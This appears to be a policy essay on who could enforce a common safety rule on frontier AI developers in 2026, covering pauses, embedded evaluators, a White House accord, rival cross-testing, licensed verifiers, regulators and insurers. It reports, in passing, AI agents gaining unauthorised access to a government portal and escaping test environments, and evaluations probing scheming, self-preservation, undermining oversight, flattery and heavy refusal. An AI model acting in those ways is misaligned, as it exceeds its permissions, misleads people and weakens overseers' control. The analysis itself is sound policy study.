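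The September pause is harder to explain because several things happened in the same week. OpenAI stopped the affected run on 20 September and decided on the wider pause afterwards. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics portal in June. The exact date of OpenAI's decision would show whether it came before or after that news.

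GPT-6.1 Astra had faults that would worry both safety researchers and paying customers. A business that lets an agent work in its files needs to know what the agent did and wants it to stay within its instructions. OpenAI might therefore have shelved the model in September for purely commercial reasons. If it released a model with the same faults after the publicity had faded, embarrassment would be the more likely reason.

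Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one caused Anthropic's November delay, but the company had other reasons for it. Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for stock market listings, and a public disaster could ruin a listing. The commentator Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers saw Amodei's earlier essay on slowing down as marketing ahead of the listing. A six-week delay costs more than an essay, so marketing is a less convincing explanation for the delay, though still a possible one.

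The delay may also help Anthropic politically, because a company that has already taken on the burden of a safeguard gains if the law requires its rivals to do the same. Amodei announced the delay in an essay in which he called for legislation, and on 30 November the leaders of both companies cited their own voluntary pauses while calling for tighter rules, according to Grande (2026).

Employees also put pressure on the developers. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave unless there was a pause. Amodei says he uses the same pressure on competitors. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's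 Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effects are usually good but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care to please Anthropic. He also thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate, so companies that copied them would still fall short.

The best evidence would come from a case in which these motives conflict. Suppose a model is profitable, customers like it, no incident has occurred, and the danger would fall on strangers who could never prove its source. A company that still held the model back while a rival was about to launch would almost certainly be acting out of concern. The limits on Astra's cyber functions partly fit this description. Internal forecasts of the revenue lost to each delay would show how much the companies expected to sacrifice, and a lawsuit might make those forecasts public.

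A delay meant to protect a company's share price keeps a dangerous model off the market just as well as one made out of conscience. But it will probably end when investors stop worrying, whether or not the model has become safer.

### Do companies already have reason enough?

According to Fladgate, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, so they don't need coordinated intervention. The events of 2026 give this view some support. Two competitors stopped valuable work without an agreement between them, and one cancelled a product within weeks of its planned launch. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's August pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period.

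His argument is stronger for failures that hurt the developer itself than for those that harm outsiders. An agent that escapes its test environment can damage the company's own systems, expose its secrets and bring in the police, and most of the year's pauses dealt with problems of this kind. Amodei (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition likewise blamed competitive pressure.

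Zuckerberg and Amodei both have interests in the argument. Meta would avoid the burdens of a common rule, and Anthropic would like its rivals to take on burdens it has already accepted. They disagree about what happens when caution becomes expensive, and the pauses of 2026 provide little evidence about that. Freedman expects the length and thoroughness of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its own model is safe. The longest delay of known length was about six weeks, and both companies had other models to sell in the meantime. Neither has yet had to decide whether to delay a model for a year when a rival was ready to launch and take its place.

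## Who could make the founders keep to a common rule?

A founder could escape most of SAFA's possible penalties by resigning, so a common rule would probably need an enforcer outside the body. The candidates are outside auditors, rival developers, licensed private verifiers, governments, and customers or insurers. Auditors see more of the founders' unreleased models than the other candidates do, but their strongest penalty is to publish unfavorable findings. Only governments can impose a penalty that a company can't avoid by leaving a private body, but by early December 2026 the US government was relying mainly on voluntary promises.

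### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators roughly the access an Anthropic employee has, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An ordinary outside tester gets a nearly finished model shortly before release. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months and can also study models in training, internal records and the people who do the work.

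Anthropic has gone further in keeping its promise. By mid-October six METR employees had company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They couldn't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less, including SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest of three tiers, which works on narrow questions and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

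A separate METR project, which began before the pledge, shows how much redactions can remove. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*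 (2026)). His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

METR has still published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. In May, METR (2026) judged that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey Anthropic cited. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could not make Anthropic act on either finding. In the two-developer game, an evaluator like METR raises q, the chance that someone detects a breach, but the penalty, F, is only embarrassment.

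OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the safety or inner workings of AI models. The blogger thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developer. Transluce gets six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR had proposed. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. An enforcer of a common rule would need to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, but thezvi points out that none of the four will do so.

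OpenAI also controls much of Apollo's contact with its staff. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from system logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but can't repeat what the engineer said.

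OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to widen these arrangements, and that assessors can ask to meet other employees. Some limits are sensible, because thieves could exploit an evaluator's employee-level access. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve members of the research teams, which is harder to justify on security grounds. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but critics with no such dispute have made similar complaints.

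Even employees willing to talk may now hesitate. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were afraid to speak, according to a repost of CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this account.

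METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models. In August it reported about $71 million in new commitments. A developer therefore can't cut METR's budget, but it can end METR's access, choose a more lenient evaluator, or define the next assessment so narrowly that it misses the problem.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to control and monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team test whether those controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to test the controls again, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for ensuring that managers fix any problems.

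The accord covers Meta, which the first round of SAFA would reportedly leave out. But it has no legal force, sets no penalties, and assigns no federal agency to supervise the companies, as Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. It also sets no technical standard for auditors. They would report whether a company's controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what those controls are meant to do. A developer that always followed a weak rule could therefore get a clean report. SAFA could fill this gap by specifying what an auditor must test.

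Officials and the companies met on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have the board committee review its compliance. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has named an auditor, but they can't check the minimum standards unless the company publishes them.

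The Federal Trade Commission can sue over deceptive statements to consumers, so it could act against a company that falsely claimed to meet the accord. The commission is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)). This threat gives companies a reason to describe their safeguards accurately, but also to promise less. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

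### Rivals as testers

Elon Musk has proposed that developers test one another's models. Competitors have the skills and computing power to find faults, and a commercial reason to look for them. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other was already selling, and they published their results together that August. The companies relaxed some of the usual safeguards so that testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, helped with misuse, or tried to preserve themselves or undermine human oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts, or schemed.

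Each company found faults in the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models were more vulnerable to jailbreaks than its own reasoning models, and that they refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Each company also praised the other, with Anthropic judging OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models.

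The praise may have been honest, or it may have been tact between two companies about to publish reports on each other. If each company can expose the other's faults, both may prefer to be gentle, and in repeated dealings they could settle into leniency as easily as into restraint. Exaggerating faults is a smaller danger, because a tester can hand over the exact prompts that made a model fail. An independent laboratory can then repeat the test, but this doesn't reveal faults that the tester found and didn't report.

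The 2025 cross-testing exercise could not have delayed a launch, because all the models were already on the market. Each company paid for its own tests and could have withdrawn at any time. Rivals can also withdraw access for commercial reasons. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken the terms of use, though Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing. For cross-testing to support a common rule, the members need a contract that guarantees access to unreleased models and requires the results to go to someone other than the two competitors. Showing a rival an unreleased model also carries antitrust risk, which is another reason to use an intermediary.

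### Licensed private verifiers

A government that lacks the staff to test frontier models could license private companies to do it. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and private regulators compete to find the best way to achieve it. The government supervises the regulators and can take away their licences.

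California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have applied a voluntary version of this idea. The state attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, based on each body's plan for keeping the risks acceptable. A certifier could have withdrawn its certificate if a developer stopped complying. Certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill offered a reward for certification rather than a penalty for going without it, so a developer that didn't fear lawsuits could have ignored it.

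Critics objected that if a certified model helped to cause a disaster, the protection would make it harder for victims to win compensation, even though they had no say in choosing the certifier. Supporters could reply that proving negligence against an AI developer is already difficult, and that a good certifier would prevent some of the harm. Whether the protection would leave victims worse off overall depends mostly on how strict the certifiers would be.

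AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require people who do AI audits under state law to register with the state, and would give the public a way to report misconduct by registered auditors. This would make it harder for developers to hire a sympathetic auditor, but the bill sets no safety level that a model must reach.

Lerner and Tirole's model predicts that competing licensed verifiers will each have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay their own verifiers. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each factory hired its own auditor. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, when the true figure was 59%.

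The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other experts repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and their factories cut pollution. These changes might work less well for AI, since soot is much easier to measure than the danger of a model, and few organisations could audit a frontier developer. But a licensing law could introduce the central fund and random assignment fairly cheaply. SAFA could do the same without waiting for a law, since it already plans to certify auditors.

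### Governments

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) went beyond voluntary certification by proposing mandatory tests for every model above a threshold of computing power. A qualified outsider would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could run the tests or authorise and inspect private testers, and the government could block a model's release if the tests revealed an unacceptable risk. Amodei called for legislation again in November. Such a law would be a full safety constraint, and a founder could not escape it by leaving SAFA.

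The European Commission already has much of this power under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model or appoint experts to do so, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.95 billion, much more than a short delay to most launches would cost.

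The Commission's power depends mainly on the European market. A developer could launch in the United States first and in Europe months later, or use a powerful model only inside its own American offices. The Commission must also prove a breach of European law, which does not require a model to pass a SAFA test. If SAFA's standard became the accepted way to show compliance, the threat of a European fine would help enforce it. Otherwise, a founder could break the common rule and still comply with European law.

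American states have weaker tools. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore its promises. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in about every eight minutes. The state can also sue under older laws. In November, California's attorney general filed a case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he described as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). No court has tested those claims yet, and a lawsuit usually comes after the harm.

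Australia plans a dedicated regulator. Its government announced on 10 November that any frontier developer operating there would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish a safety framework and keep up with new rules. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government promised "significant penalties" but has not set their size, decided which companies the law will cover, or said what counts as an independent evaluation. Giving evaluators a legal right of access would be clearly better than having them depend on an invitation. But the six duties do not include approval before release, and a developer that found them too strict could leave Australia, a market of about 27 million people, without losing much.

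Government control faces serious objections. Regulators often lack the information to weigh costs and benefits well, as Amodei acknowledges, and rules written too early may require pointless work and miss the real danger. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, critics also fear that regulation would entrench the biggest AI companies. Officials may be slow too, as with the US generator rule, which is still unfinished after 20 years.

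Governments could also abuse the power to block a model for political ends. In February 2026 the US Defense Department moved to treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A government that could stop any release might demand similar concessions as a condition of approval. Amodei proposes limiting the power to the four named dangers and adding protections against favouritism. Published test results and a quick appeal to a court would help, although judges tend to defer to officials who cite national security.

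These objections are strongest against an agency that creates its own tests and is accountable to no one, and weaker against a backstop like the SEC, which leaves most of the technical work to FINRA.

### Customers and insurers

Large customers ask AI developers for certificates, but these mostly cover the wrong dangers. Banks commonly want proof that a supplier protects their data, and US federal agencies generally require a security authorisation for the cloud services they use. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025 under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. The standard covers how a company manages AI, so the certificate doesn't show that any model has passed a test for biological weapons risk.

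There is no public sign that any major customer refuses to buy frontier models that haven't passed such a test. A single bank has little reason to refuse, since it would have to accept the delay while most of the protection went to others. Governments have more reason, because they buy AI and are also responsible for public safety. If several of them bought only from developers that complied with SAFA's rules, a founder that broke the rules would lose substantial revenue, even without a new law. But a customer sees only what the certificate covers, so the founders could keep their contracts by making the certificate easy to obtain.

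Insurers have a more direct interest because they pay for some of the harm. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded in 2025, links insurance to its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which covers matters such as data leaks, harmful output and unsafe actions. A company that wants the insurance has its agent tested against the standard. This insurance is mainly for businesses that sell or use agents, and it doesn't control when a frontier developer may release a model.

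Many traditional insurers have moved to exclude AI risks, which leaves them no reason to inspect those risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording in business policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. Developers would also have no insurer's conditions to meet if they paid legal claims themselves. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to cover possible claims, because insurers were unwilling to offer enough protection.

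Nuclear operators couldn't easily escape their insurer, because the law required them to have cover. A similar law for frontier developers would give insurers a reason to demand inspections and charge careless companies more. It would work best for accidents that are fairly common and limited in size, because insurers could learn from them. Insurers have no record they could use to price a catastrophe, and the worst catastrophe could bankrupt both the insurer and the developer.

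| Possible enforcer | What it can see | What it can impose | Who pays | How a founder could escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models and internal records, within agreed limits | Publicity | Donors, for METR; arrangements for others vary | Narrow the scope, redact evidence or end access |
| Rival developers | Models on sale; unreleased ones only by agreement | Publicity | Each developer | Withdraw, or agree to be gentle with each other |
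| Licensed verifiers | Whatever the licence or contract requires | Loss of a certificate and any legal protection it brings | Usually the developer | Choose a lenient verifier or go without |
| Governments | Whatever the law lets them demand | Fines and, in the EU, withdrawal of a model | Mostly taxpayers | Avoid the market, or lobby against the law |
| Customers and insurers | Certificates and the developer's own answers | Lost sales, higher premiums or no cover | Customers, through prices and premiums | Find other buyers or pay its own claims |

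### How to score a charter

A reader can judge a founder-run body by its charter before the body makes any decisions. The test below has seven conditions, each worth up to two points. A condition the charter leaves out scores zero, and one it postpones scores at most one point, because founders can promise anything for later. The last two columns apply the test to the Frontier Model Forum and to Hassabis's proposal of July 2026.

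| Condition | Two points | One point | Forum | July proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent majority | People with no financial tie to members hold most votes | They hold some votes | 0 | 2 |
| Published votes | The public sees each vote, with reasons | The public sees only the result | 0 | 0 |
| Access to unreleased models | The body can test any frontier model, including those used internally | Access is voluntary or comes only just before release | 0 | 1 |
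| Power to delay release | A failed model stays off the market until someone other than its developer approves it | The power begins only at a later stage | 0 | 1 |
| Penalties | Members owe them even after resigning, as with a forfeited deposit | Members can avoid them by leaving | 0 | 0 |
| Funding that founders cannot withdraw | Members pay several years in advance, or by a compulsory levy | Members pledge several years of funding | 1 | 0 |
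| Government backstop | A public authority can change the rules and overturn decisions | A public authority has oversight, with unspecified powers | 0 | 1 |
| Total out of 14 | | | 1 | 5 |

The Forum, which doesn't claim to be a regulator, gets its point because members must fund its safety work for at least three years. Hassabis's proposal loses points mainly because he left the details open. For example, he proposed an independent majority but no penalties, and he didn't explain how the body would keep its funding if the founders disliked its decisions. By early December, SAFA had not published a charter to score.

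A high total can be misleading. A charter with an independent majority, published votes, full access to unreleased models and five years of funding paid in advance would score 8, more than Hassabis's proposal, even if it had no power to delay a release, no penalties and no government backstop. Its founders could still launch a model immediately after it failed testing. A body that scores zero on the power to delay can't constrain its founders on safety, whatever its total, and if it has that power but no penalties, founders can ignore its decisions.

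The amendment clause needs checking too. If the founders can change the charter by their own vote, no condition should score more than one point, because they could remove it as soon as it delayed an important model.
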